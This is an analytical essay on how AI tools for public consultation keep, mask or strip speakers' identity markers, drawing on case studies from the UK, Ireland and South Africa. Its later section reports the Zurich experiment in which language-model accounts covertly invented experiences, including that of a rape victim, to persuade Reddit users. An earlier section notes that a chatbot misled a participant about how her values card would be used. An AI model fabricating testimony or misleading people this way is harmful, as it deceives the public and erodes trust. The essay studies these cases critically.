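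The models were about equally likely to recognise the risk of suicide and offer crisis resources whichever group the writer belonged to. But some explained the distress differently depending on the group. In two sets of posts about suicide or self-harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% and 8.7% of its answers, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. When a post mentioned being worried about rent, one model's answer mentioned "financial worries" if the writer was white, but "your immigration status" instead if the writer was an immigrant.

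Goel and colleagues connect this to Alcoff's work on speaking for others, because the model replaces the person's account with a familiar story about their group. They acknowledge that the story may sometimes be true even if the post doesn't support it. Models varied widely in how often they made this mistake, and one almost never did.

These experiments tested replies to individuals, but a summariser could make the same mistake. If a participant wrote "As a Deaf person who signs, I found that your feedback link is broken", the summariser might file the comment under accessibility for deaf people even though the link was broken for everyone. Removing the opening phrase would prevent that error, but it would also remove it from comments about signers' own terms, where it is relevant.

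Better instructions may avoid some of that loss. Goel and colleagues also tested a prompt, written with a clinician, that told models how to acknowledge what people had disclosed and respond to different levels of risk. With this prompt, the share of answers attributing distress to identity fell to 0.3% in one set of posts and 0.8% in the other, across all the models. However, the models also engaged less with identity in general, so the prompt may have suppressed some relevant mentions as well as unsupported ones.

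### Testing the same comments with and without markers

None of these experiments had models summarize the same real comments with markers kept, masked and stripped, and then compared the summaries. An agency choosing among these approaches would learn much more from that comparison than from ratings of tweets or job applicants.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about an American rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. The comments were suitable for studying speaker markers, but the experiment varied the model and the wording of the prompt instead. The models identified whether comments supported or opposed the rule with average accuracies of 93% to 96%, measured against 150 comments that people had labelled. But they organised the arguments very differently, with the average number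 of themes ranging from 137 for one model to 237 for another.

The similarity of two sets of themes was measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. It averaged 0.03 between different models and only 0.13 when the same model was given differently worded prompts. Some of this disagreement is superficial, because the measure counts "cost" and "expense" as different themes. Even so, someone who ran a model once with markers and once without could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the markers. A fair test would need several models, each run repeatedly with and without markers.

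Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories made their answers much more alike. Najera and colleagues argue that this hid disagreement without resolving it, since a comment that makes several arguments still has to go into one category. A test of markers should therefore examine the written summaries as well as the category counts. If markers affect only how a summary explains an objection, the counts could be the same with and without them.

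Researchers could test this with the invented consultation on "hearing impaired", in which 32 of the 40 Deaf signers objected to the term. They could run it with markers kept, masked and stripped, and check whether each summary reports how strongly signers objected and gives their reasons correctly, without inventing any. They should also check whether each summary mentions the eight signers who didn't object, because "Deaf signers reject the term" would identify the group but omit the disagreement within it.

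## What systems that collect public views do with markers

Systems that collect public views keep, mask or strip speaker markers, usually as a side effect of another design choice. Their designers have rarely measured how this affects testimony, but they have described the steps in enough detail for us to trace what happens to a comment.

### From a personal story to a values card

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot asks people about their own experience more persistently than in most consultations, but almost none of that experience appears in the output. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried the method on 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. They wanted a shared set of values that a developer could use to train a model. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests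 to ChatGPT, such as a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot, built on GPT-4, then asked what ChatGPT should take into account when it replied.

People tend to answer such questions with rules or slogans, so the chatbot follows up by asking about a real choice they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. It turns the answers into a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

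One participant began, "Do what Jesus would want you to do", and called abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision she had faced, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant while she was a Christian at college. She had been scared and worried, and would have had an abortion, but had since stopped being pro-choice. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card omits the pregnancy scare and her change of mind.

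The card also misstated her position. She objected that it would lead ChatGPT to encourage Muslims and Buddhists in their faiths, which would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. This was misleading, because the exercise was meant to build a common guide for a model. She then accepted the card for use "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting it, and the published transcript ends without a revised version.

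### How a value rises without a label

Once a participant has a card, the system checks whether someone else has expressed the same value. If so, it shows the participant the existing card and asks how well it fits. GPT-4 then picks pairs of related values and writes short first-person stories about invented people who move from one value to the other. In one story, the narrator used to believe in discipline, got absorbed in astronomy after talking to a friend, and now believes in curiosity. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the narrator became wiser. If a majority agrees, the system adds a link from the first value to the second. The trial produced 85 values and 100 links.

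The system ranks the values with PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for web pages. A value scores highly if it has links from other values that themselves score highly. In the standard formula, the score of value v is

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ PR(u)/L(u),

where N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with a link to v, L(u) is the number of links that leave u, and d is usually 0.85.

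Suppose participants compare five values, P, Q, R, X and Y. They judge X to be wiser than P, Q and R, and Y to be wiser than X. X has three incoming links and Y has only one, so X would rank first in a simple count of links. Under PageRank, P, Q and R each score 0.03, X scores about 0.107 and Y about 0.121. Y ranks first because X's score counts towards Y's. The formula takes no account of who made each judgement, so in that respect it meets the anonymity condition.

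Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether this ranking would pick out values held by people with relevant experience. They used a language model to search the transcripts for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 such conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22%). The participants who judged this value had not been told whose it was. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, although it slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes.

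This result is encouraging for people who favour masking, but it is weak evidence. It concerns one value in one scenario, and more than three-quarters of the 60 conversations produced a different value. The paper doesn't report how the other 19 values fared as a group. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card also seems to meet the search criterion, since she had expected to have an abortion if she was pregnant. Her value lost to one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises individual conscience. So the ranking promoted the most common view among people with experience and demoted at least one other view from that group.

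The result also lacks a comparison. Some value has to rank first, and people who had never considered an abortion may have expressed "Informed Autonomy" too. A better test would check whether values from people with experience generally rise further than values from everyone else.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 chose which values to compare and was instructed to make each change of mind look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If it is biased toward autonomy over obedience, it may write better stories about people who come to value autonomy. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using participants' own accounts of how their values changed. That would restore some of the testimony the cards leave out, including this participant's account of why she stopped being pro-choice.

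Even with better evidence, the method would suit only comments that readers can assess by thinking about them, without knowing who made them, such as a claim that informed autonomy is a good value. It would not suit a comment about whether Deaf signers use the term "hearing impaired", because nobody can work that out by reflection.

### Statements and group positions

Moral Graph Elicitation was partly a response to Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2023. In the earlier design, members of the public wrote short statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's statements on Pol.is, a platform that sorts participants into clusters by how they vote. Statements with broad support became principles for training a model, and the process favoured those that several clusters supported.

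A participant could include a standpoint cue in a statement, and voters would see it. But the final list is a set of instructions for a model, so information about the speaker is of little use there. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the process often produced vague statements, such as "The AI should be fun." They were promoting a rival method, so they probably chose unflattering examples. Still, favoring statements with broad support puts a small group with an unusual need at a disadvantage. In the invented consultation, a rule about how to refer to Deaf signers would need votes from many hearing people who had never thought about the question and would learn why it mattered only if the statement explained it.

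The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, uses a model as a mediator. People write their opinions on a divisive issue, and the model drafts a statement for the whole group, then revises it in response to their criticisms. According to Sharoff, the study involved 5,734 UK residents, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. The revised statements mentioned minority criticisms, but participants' views shifted more often towards the majority position.

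Markers are hard to preserve in a group statement. If a Deaf signer writes "We don't use that term", her "we" means signers, while the "we" of the group statement means everybody in the discussion. The model would have to write something like "Deaf members of the group told us that signers don't use the term" to keep both the claim and its source.

Newer deliberation platforms focus more on how participants treat each other. Enríquez and colleagues describe platforms that limit how often people can comment, make them engage with other views before adding their own, and show how opinions are distributed. These measures stop a few people from dominating, but they don't settle whether participants should see who is speaking.

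### Choosing the jury

Jury learning takes raters' identities into account, unlike a ranking that ignores identity. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for tasks such as detecting offensive posts. A model uses each rater's past answers and background to predict how that rater would judge a new post. The system's operator decides how many seats each group gets on a simulated jury, and the jurors' predicted ratings determine the result.

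The operator can decide the outcome by choosing how many jurors are signers. In the invented consultation, 80% of signers and 5% of other commenters object to "hearing impaired". On average, about 49% of a twelve-person jury with seven signers would object, compared with 55% if it had eight. An operator who wanted a particular answer could therefore change which side had the majority by reassigning one seat.

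The choice of whose experience counts is at least visible, and other people can argue about it. Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't require anyone to make that choice in advance, but it can't guarantee that a small affected group will have any influence. Jury learning can, if the operator wants it to. But its markers describe the people who judge a post, and the post's writer needn't be identified. An agency can therefore use a jury to learn how signers would probably react to a term, but not what happened to one of them at a hospital desk.

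### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The UK Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year. It developed the Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool had analysed about 200,000 responses by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

Suppose somebody writes, "As a wheelchair user, I missed my train on Tuesday because nobody could find the ramp." A language model reads the response in a batch with others and lists the themes it finds. It does this several times, with the responses in a different random order each time, and another step merges the lists. Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the themes. Reviewers in real consultations had trouble deciding whether to keep one general theme on accessible travel or a separate one for each mode of transport. Finally, several models decide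 by majority vote which of the approved themes apply to each response. The ramp comment might get a 1 under "accessible travel" and a 0 under every other theme.

The department keeps demographic variables out of the instructions it gives the models. As with Consult, this hides the identity that people give in a separate box but keeps phrases in the comment itself, such as "As a wheelchair user". Translation can also remove markers before the models see a comment. For a survey of Kharkiv residents, government translators put 377 responses into English, which probably removed any signs of dialect.

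Two optional features could help preserve testimony. Officials can ask the tool for separate lists of themes for different kinds of respondent, such as organisations and members of the public. They can also have it flag responses that contain personal experiences or disability perspectives, and the ramp comment contains both.

The tool also looks for "golden insights", which are rare themes that may matter to policy. Across four live exercises, officials' final lists contained 749 of these and 480 main themes. The department reports that the tool found 90% of the rare themes by itself. However, the department calculated this figure by counting how many themes reviewers added or changed, and the reviewers generally read only a sample of the responses.

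In the department's example, someone with 5,000 responses should start by reading 120. That is enough to be about 95% sure of seeing every theme that occurs in at least 5% of responses. But if only ten people had written about missing ramps, there would be a 78% chance that none of them appeared in the sample. If the tool missed their point, the reviewer probably would too, and the score would not change.

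### Whether accuracy differs between groups

The Department for Transport's report investigated whether its AI tool was systematically less accurate for certain demographic groups and found no evidence that it was. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* mistakenly stated that the report had found such a disparity.

The test compared the tool's choice of themes with human analysts' choices for 3,612 answers to three questions. It scored each answer with F₁, which combines precision, P (the share of the tool's themes that the humans also chose), and recall, R (the share of the humans' themes that the tool found):

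F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

If the humans chose three themes and the tool found two of them and no others, P would be 1, R would be 2/3 and F₁ would be 0.8. The researchers then estimated how F₁ varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant. These are some of the results:

| Group | People per question | Compared with | Difference in F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 307 | White | +0.03 (significant) |
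| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups | 202 | White | +0.03 (significant) |
| Black or Black British | 270 | White | +0.02 |
| Disabled | 226 | Not disabled | +0.01 |
| English not main language | 129 | English main language | −0.01 |

The only statistically significant differences favoured minority groups, and they were small. They disappeared in most of the checks that examined each question and each measure separately. Together, the characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy.

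This doesn't show that the tool treats everyone equally well. The Department for Transport recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research, so most were probably comfortable with written English. Only 11 people were aged 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse either group. The estimate for people whose main language isn't English is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.05 to an advantage of about 0.03. The human analysts could also have misread some groups' answers in the same way as the tool, in which case the shared mistake would count as a success in F₁.

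The test also covered only the last stage, in which models match responses to a human-written list of themes. It didn't check whether the tool overlooks some groups' concerns when it writes the list itself, and the department acknowledges that bias could arise there.

The government tested its other tool, Consult, on real responses from a group with much more at stake. The Department for Work and Pensions was consulting on changes to health and disability benefits, and 125 reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to each response. In the larger of two rounds, they left the themes unchanged for 73% of 70,738 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The tool's accuracy didn't differ between people who said they had a health condition or disability and people who said they didn't. When the reviewers made changes, they added themes almost three times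 as often as they removed them, so they thought the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

Neither evaluation measured whether testimony was preserved. Filing the ramp comment under "accessible travel" would score as fully accurate, but the official would still know nothing about the ramp unless the list of themes was very detailed or somebody read the comment.

### Turning stories into arguments

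Like Young, Sharoff sees that official forums often favour formal reasoning, so he wants models to turn personal stories into structured arguments. He thinks a model could explain a story and draw out its general point so that its force is "legible in institutional contexts". Experts may know more about a decision's legal and economic consequences, but he argues that people with direct experience still need to inform it.

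He doesn't report testing this kind of conversion, but his account of academic writing illustrates what can be lost. When "how quickly cracks grow in glass" becomes "glass crack growth rate", the phrase is convenient for specialists but no longer shows how the words relate to each other.

A model might similarly turn the story of the trucker on the exit ramp into an argument that drivers close to home should be allowed to finish their journey. That argument is clear and easy to answer, but the trucker blamed the electronic recorder, not the limit on driving hours. The argument replaces his complaint with a request to relax the limit, which the agency would probably refuse.

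Beth Simone Noveck makes a broader objection in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026). She supports using AI to help governments listen, but argues that anyone who condenses public input also decides "what becomes visible" and what disappears. She wants summaries to be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements and let readers trace each point to the evidence behind it. She also wants people to be able to contest how a summary represents them, and governments to connect what they hear to decisions.

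Traceability would answer much of the objection to Sharoff's idea, because an official could read the trucker's argument first and then check it against his story. Giving people a way to contest a summary is harder. DSIT states that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and leaves each department to deal with complaints about how it handled a response. Showing people the converted version before they submit it would correct some errors, but only if their objections lead to changes. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card objected three times, and the published card still lacks her condition.

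### Four designs compared

The systems combine four basic ways of handling a marker. The fourth is linking, in which software works with a short claim or theme but keeps a connection to the original comment.

| Design | What the model reads | What the official can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The whole comment | Who made the claim, if the output includes it | The reader or model may penalise the speaker or give the label too much weight |
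| Strip | A version without markers | Only the content that remains | Nobody can recover differences between groups |
| Mask | A version without markers, with the details stored elsewhere | Group differences, after scoring | The model may misunderstand claims that depend on the speaker |
| Link | A claim, a theme or the whole comment | The original words, on request | Officials may never look at them |

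Most real systems use more than one of these. The Consultation Analysis Tool keeps markers in the text it gives its models but leaves them out of the theme counts. Officials who draft the consultation report go back to the responses for quotations, so some testimony can still appear in the report. Consult's dashboard lets officials open the original responses. Moral Graph Elicitation leaves the speaker out of its cards, but its designers say that anyone auditing the result can trace a winning value back to individual participants' input.

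A link can't undo the effects of an earlier step. If a model has given a comment the wrong theme, an official who opens that theme to look for testimony won't find it. If the system has merged 13 people's values into one card, the link leads to 13 different stories, and reading only one could be misleading. Showing the original words also brings back the risks that masking was meant to prevent, because an official who opens a comment will see the writer's dialect and perhaps enough detail to recognise a colleague.

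An agency can reduce these risks by masking answers it only needs to count and sending an official the original of any personal account or any claim about how a group lives or talks. It should remove details that identify the writer unless the writer agrees to share them.

The reading is manageable for many consultations. The Department for Transport considers 15,000 responses a medium-sized exercise. In the DOCKET study of American rulemaking, 5.8% of the public's claims were experiential. If a model flagged the same share of these responses, officials would have 870 to read. The department's theme reviewers took one to five hours per 100 responses, so at that pace the reading would take 9 to 44 hours. Officials should also read a random sample of the responses that the model didn't flag, to check whether it is missing testimony that doesn't begin with "as a".

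## Case reports of testimony that was misread, heard or invented

The original of a personal account helps only if someone kept it and the reader can follow it. In April 1996 Notrose Nobomvu Konile testified about the police killing of her son to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights violations under apartheid. She spoke Xhosa, and an interpreter translated as she went. The English transcript became the public record, and many people who read it couldn't make sense of her testimony.

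A single case like hers can prove that a failure is possible and, if the documents survive, show where it happened, but an agency can't use it to estimate how often testimony goes wrong. Doctors likewise report unusual side effects to show that they can occur, before anyone has counted how many patients have them. Researchers tend to choose striking cases, so a published one is seldom typical.

### Mrs Konile and the rock

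Konile's son Zabonke was one of seven young men whom security police ambushed in the Cape Town township of Gugulethu on 3 March 1986. Former guerrillas who now spied for the police had lured the men with an offer of military training. Afterwards somebody put guns and grenades on the bodies for a television crew to film. Four of the mothers testified, and Konile spoke last. According to the Mail & Guardian's *The dream truths of Notrose Konile* (2009), the others described what their sons wore that day and how they waited for them to come home, while Konile talked about a goat, a bad dream and a rock.

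In the official English version, she went to "pick up coals" one Thursday and a big rock knocked her down, trapping her from eleven o'clock until about five. She asked for water, and when there was none she begged another woman to urinate on a plate so she could drink the urine. Doctors then sent her away from the hospital. The passage ends, "I am no-one – I am nothing, what is ANC, what is ANC." The ANC, or African National Congress, was her son's liberation movement, so a reader could easily conclude that she had no idea what he had died for.

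In *Ndabethwa lilitye* (2007), the psychologist Kopano Ratele, the Xhosa linguist Nosisi Mpolweni-Zantsi and the poet Antjie Krog, who had reported on the commission, traced how this passage came about. They too found the English largely incoherent at first and wondered whether the interpreter had failed or the witness was confused. They ordered the recording from the national archives, transcribed the Xhosa and translated it again.

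On the tape, the doctor asks the question about the ANC. Someone had told him that Konile's son was a member, perhaps in the hope that he would treat her, and he replied, "What is ANC anyway, what is ANC?" The interpreter's English isn't exactly wrong, because the words come after the doctor's order to go back under the rocks. But nothing in the interpreter's voice or the transcript marked the question as his. The model made a similar mistake when it extracted a claim from Katja Grace's essay and presented an opinion she was discussing as her own.

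| Part of the testimony | Official English record | Retranslation from the tape |
|---|---|---|
| Where Konile lives | "Indistinct" | Indwe, a village in the Eastern Cape |
| What she was doing | Picking up coals | Digging for coal |
| What the rock did | "hit me on my waist" | Landed on her waist and nearly buried her |
| When people got her out | Around 5 pm | 4 pm |
| Who asks what the ANC is | Apparently Konile | The doctor |
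| The goat | Apparently something that happened | A dream |

The place name made the biggest difference. The interpreter had said it correctly, but whoever typed up the English didn't recognise it. Because the other mothers lived in Cape Town, the researchers assumed that Konile did too. Nobody digs for coal there, so the accident seemed impossible. Then Mpolweni-Zantsi noticed that Konile pronounced the Xhosa words for "mortuary" and "comrade" as people do in rural Transkei. The team went back to the beginning of the tape and heard "Indwe".

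Translation had removed Konile's accent, a speaker marker that had no bearing on whether she was right but was the clue to where her story took place. In their first guess, the researchers had filled a gap in her testimony with what was true of the others in her group. A summariser does the same when it puts a comment in a cluster and describes the cluster.

Other losses were harder for an outsider to notice. Konile had wanted to bury Zabonke in Indwe, but the police refused. Ratele and colleagues explain that in Xhosa tradition, burial near the ancestors keeps the dead person under their protection. Konile said "I gave up" when she described this refusal, not the killing. Xhosa speakers also associate urine with healing, so asking for it wasn't only a sign of degradation. The transcript left out an exclamation about how hard her life was and the fact that she began to cry.

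Anyone who knows Xhosa can verify some of these corrections by listening for "Indwe" or checking who asks about the ANC. The meaning of the rock is less certain, and the three researchers read it differently. Krog doubted that there was a boulder large enough to pin someone down, and treated it as an image Konile used to convey her isolation. Mpolweni-Zantsi described the coal, the rock and the urine as "real manifestations" of poverty, and Ratele thought the rock was both literal and metaphorical. The simplest reading is that some rock fell on a woman who was digging for coal. If so, a symbolic reading risks treating a real injury as a metaphor.

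The team finished the essay before asking Konile herself. They visited her in Indwe afterwards, and later interviewed her for their 2009 book, *There Was This Goat*. *Narrating an Other and Each Other* (Siméus, 2018) examines how that book constructs a self for her. Extra context makes a better reading possible, but it also gives an interpreter more material to build a meaning the speaker didn't intend.

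Sharing a background with the speaker didn't guarantee understanding either. Ratele helped translate the Xhosa and writes as an African about other Africans, yet he had more trouble following Konile than Mpolweni-Zantsi did. He finally judged Konile "coherent but strange". An agency that asks one Deaf employee to explain every Deaf commenter could have the same problem.

In *Not Quite Reconciliation*, Foster (2012) calls the book unusual for focusing on a single testimony. The researchers chose that testimony because it seemed so strange, so it can't show how many of the commission's other transcripts contain such errors. The essay doesn't show that the errors changed any official finding, but it does show that testimony that made sense can become baffling in translation. People could discover this only because an archive had kept the tape. An agency that translates comments should keep the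 originals too, and a reader who finds a translated comment bizarre should have somebody check the translation before setting the comment aside.

### Six recordings for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly used personal testimony without revealing who the speakers were. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026), the state set it up in 2016 amid growing calls to review the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. The amendment recognised the unborn's right to life as equal to the mother's, and in practice it ruled out nearly all abortions. A judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired the assembly, and its 99 other members came from the general public.

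The assembly's members heard from medical, legal and ethical experts first, but repeatedly asked to hear from women the amendment had affected. Laffoy agreed in *Remarks by the Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy* that this mattered because most members wouldn't have had such experiences. The assembly had received more than 13,000 submissions, including over 200 personal stories from individuals and many more through advocacy groups. On 4 March 2017 it played recordings of six women.

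The Citizens' Assembly's *First Hand Experiences at the Assembly* (2017) describes how the organisers made the recordings. Laffoy first considered women who had written in directly and were willing to share their stories. She asked a representative group to help find one of the six, so that they would cover a broader range of circumstances. Staff from the health service's crisis pregnancy programme and academics at Maynooth University helped her choose.

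Mary Ryan, a therapist and researcher at Maynooth, interviewed each woman. She asked about the circumstances of the pregnancy, what led to the decision, how the woman made it, what carrying it out involved, and how she had been since. An editor cut each interview to about seven minutes and removed identifying details. Every woman received the edited version before the meeting and could have anything she had said removed. The organisers did not publish the full interviews.

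Some of the six women had asked for anonymity, so the organisers gave it to all of them. They kept the women's real voices because they thought the drawbacks of distorting them might outweigh the benefits, but warned the women that somebody might recognise them. Listeners could hear an accent, hesitation and distress, but not a name or a home town.

These recordings kept their meaning after identifying details were removed, though not every comment would. A woman's account of how she learned that her baby would not live, and what she did next, can stay intact without her name. Similarly, an agency could keep "I am Deaf and I sign" in a written comment while deleting the name of the hospital. Choosing what to remove takes some care. An editor working with the speaker can ask whether a detail is safe to leave in, but a program that deletes anything potentially identifying can't check with the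 speaker.

Laffoy did not remove the women's opinions about the amendment. She said that censoring them would have been very inappropriate, but told the members that they might "draw different conclusions" from an experience than the woman herself did. The live broadcast stopped for three minutes after each recording so that members could reflect. They were then to discuss the recordings in private, which would let them speak frankly but keep their reactions out of the broadcast.

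The members voted on 22 and 23 April. South East Radio's *Citizens Assembly Recommends 8th Amendment Referendum* reports that more than 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full. In a later ballot, 57% voted to let parliament decide the law on abortion instead of adding new wording on abortion to the constitution. Amnesty International, which campaigned for reform, reports a two-thirds majority for allowing abortion on request, at least in early pregnancy.

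Nobody can tell from these votes how the recordings affected them, because every member heard the recordings, along with weeks of expert evidence, and there is no comparison group. In a national referendum in May 2018, about 66% of voters backed repealing the amendment. Most of them had presumably not heard the six recordings, although many would have heard other women's stories during the campaign. The assembly might well have reached the same result without the recordings.

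An Irish Times opinion article, *The abortion stories the Citizen’s Assembly was not allowed to hear*, objected to the selection. It complained that each woman got seven minutes when experts got 15, and criticised how the least advantaged women's stories were handled. Supporters of the amendment could object that it was meant to protect unborn children, who could not speak for themselves in any recording.

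An assembly spokesperson quoted in The Journal (2017) said the organisers had tried to make the stories representative of the submissions, and that one of the women had chosen not to have an abortion. But the submissions weren't a random sample of affected women. Abortion Rights Campaign's *We want your voices to be heard at the Citizens Assembly* encouraged women who had used abortion services to write in, and offered prompts to help them begin. That was a legitimate way to help people take part, but it affected which stories the assembly received. Women who regretted an abortion, or who had been unable to travel for one and never told anybody, may have been less likely to write in.

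Six stories could show members how the law affected particular people, but not how common each experience was. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly hears from women affected by Eighth Amendment* reports that one woman said "they made me feel my life didn't matter". Laffoy acknowledged that the selection was incomplete and directed members to a document containing the personal submissions, where they could look for experiences that the six stories had left out.

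Emotional influence is a worry because a moving story can lead listeners to overlook people who aren't in it. Experiments suggest that personal stories make people respect a speaker more, but it is less clear whether they change anyone's position. Some of the emotion was also relevant, since anyone deciding whether to keep a law needs to know how much distress it causes, and neutral language could understate that. The organisers' precautions were sensible because members had already heard the experts and had seven weeks to reconsider before the vote. A vote straight after the recordings would have deserved more suspicion.

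### Invented experience on r/ChangeMyView

The Irish organisers met the women whose stories they broadcast, but visitors to r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, usually know each other only by account name. People post an opinion there for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a preliminary report by researchers from the University of Zurich, describes how they secretly posted replies written by language models between November 2024 and March 2025. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's earlier posts. The third version used a model trained on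 past replies that had earned deltas. A system generated 16 drafts, a model picked the best one, and an account posted it after a short delay to look more natural.

Some accounts described invented experiences. The moderators' announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, lists claims to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The supposed rape victim gave his age and that of the woman he accused, and said that she had targeted other boys and that the laws on reporting were different at the time.

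The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosing the AI in the comments would have made the study unworkable. A university spokeswoman confirmed to Ho (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project. The moderators replied that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, but initially said that the risks were minimal and that it couldn't stop publication. The researchers dropped the study after the backlash.

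This seems harmful if the forum depends on people believing each other. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't "engaging with bots". A real survivor who posts there now may face doubts unrelated to what she writes. This is also a credibility discount, but it comes from suspicion of machines rather than prejudice against her group.

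The replies apparently persuaded people. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. However, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, after discarding those that users had deleted. If posters who disliked a reply were more likely to delete the whole discussion, these success rates are too high.

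They also report that no forum user suggested that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, since the moderators had to assure people that discussing the fake accounts wouldn't break Rule 3, which suggests that the rules normally discouraged such accusations. And not everybody missed the deception, since Reddit had removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service by the time the moderators received the list.

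### How often the bots claimed experience

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, after the moderators released them. They recorded whether each comment adopted an identity by claiming in the first person to belong to a social group or profession or to have had a defining experience. They separately recorded "experiential authority", a claim based on direct personal experience.

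| Feature | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts an identity | 657 | 42.9% |
| Refers to the other person's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Claims authority from experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Claims formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |

The bots cited experience far more often than qualifications. Claims of authority from experience appeared in 991 comments, while 657 adopted an identity, so at least 334 comments, or about 22% of the total, claimed experience without adopting an identity. In one, the bot claimed to have "met construction workers" who explained social issues better than political analysts did. A filter that looked only for phrases such as "as a survivor" would miss many of these claims.

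The counts come from labels assigned by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments that it had labelled as containing identity claims or references and 50 that it hadn't, and found no systematic errors. For authority claims, they relied on an earlier check of the same categories. They report agreement rates of around 95% between the model and human annotators, but these are for a different set of labels, which concern biases in reasoning. The figures of 42.9% and 64.7% are good estimates of how common the claims were, but the checks don't support precision to a tenth of a percent.

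Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the bots behaved very differently from people on the forum. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments there, most comments made no claim to authority. Those studies used other discussions, so differences in topic or date could explain part of the gap. They list comparing the bots' comments with human comments from the same threads as a priority for future work.

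The analysis also can't show that the invented identities persuaded anyone. The experimenters didn't randomise which comments contained an identity claim, and the released data don't indicate which of the three versions a comment came from. Perhaps identity claims were more common on personal topics, where posters are more or less willing to change their minds for other reasons. The original experiment can't show it either. It randomised personalisation, but that changed the information the models were given about the poster, and it made almost no difference. A proper test would show consenting readers the same argument with and without the invented experience.

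The corpus shows that models can produce testimony in bulk, with the detail that usually makes it convincing. When a person writes a comment, "I was stuck there on Tuesday" is better evidence than "as a wheelchair user", but a model can invent both equally easily. To protect itself, an agency needs details it can check, such as whether the lift at that station was out of order on Tuesday.

Arguments depend less than testimony on who wrote them. In another of the covert comments, the model argued that the size of the United States is no barrier to public transport, because China and Russia run excellent railways across huge territories. Readers can look up those railways and judge the reasoning, but they have only the writer's word for the story of the abused teenager.

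### Confirming that an experience is real

Removing all claims of experience would remove the fake ones, but also the evidence that the agency wanted. Verified recruitment is an alternative. The Irish organisers knew who the women were, arranged face-to-face interviews, and had each woman sign a consent form in front of someone from the assembly. The public received the accounts without the names, and the organisers could vouch that a real person had given each one. The published arrangements don't mention checking medical records, so the organisers relied on Ryan's judgement and the women's honesty about whether the events had happened.

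Checking records would have meant asking some women to document a crime, because ending a pregnancy at home with pills was illegal in Ireland in 2017. An undocumented migrant who comments on an immigration rule is in a similar position. People with the strongest reasons to hide are often those a rule affects most, so strict verification can exclude the testimony that an agency is least likely to get elsewhere.

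Honest people's records can also contain errors. Konile's identity document had one of her names wrong, the commission's transcript had her surname wrong, and the South African History Archive lists her as "Ms Khonele". An automated system that compared her name across those records could have rejected a real witness, yet it would accept a fraudster with a stolen document.

An intermediary can confirm a fact without passing on a name. When the Abortion Rights Campaign collected stories, only two people could access the email account that received them. A Deaf association could similarly confirm that a commenter signs without telling the agency anything else about her. But she would have to trust the association, which may hold a position on the issue. If it opposed the term "hearing impaired", some of the eight invented signers who didn't mind the term might not want to ask it for a certificate.

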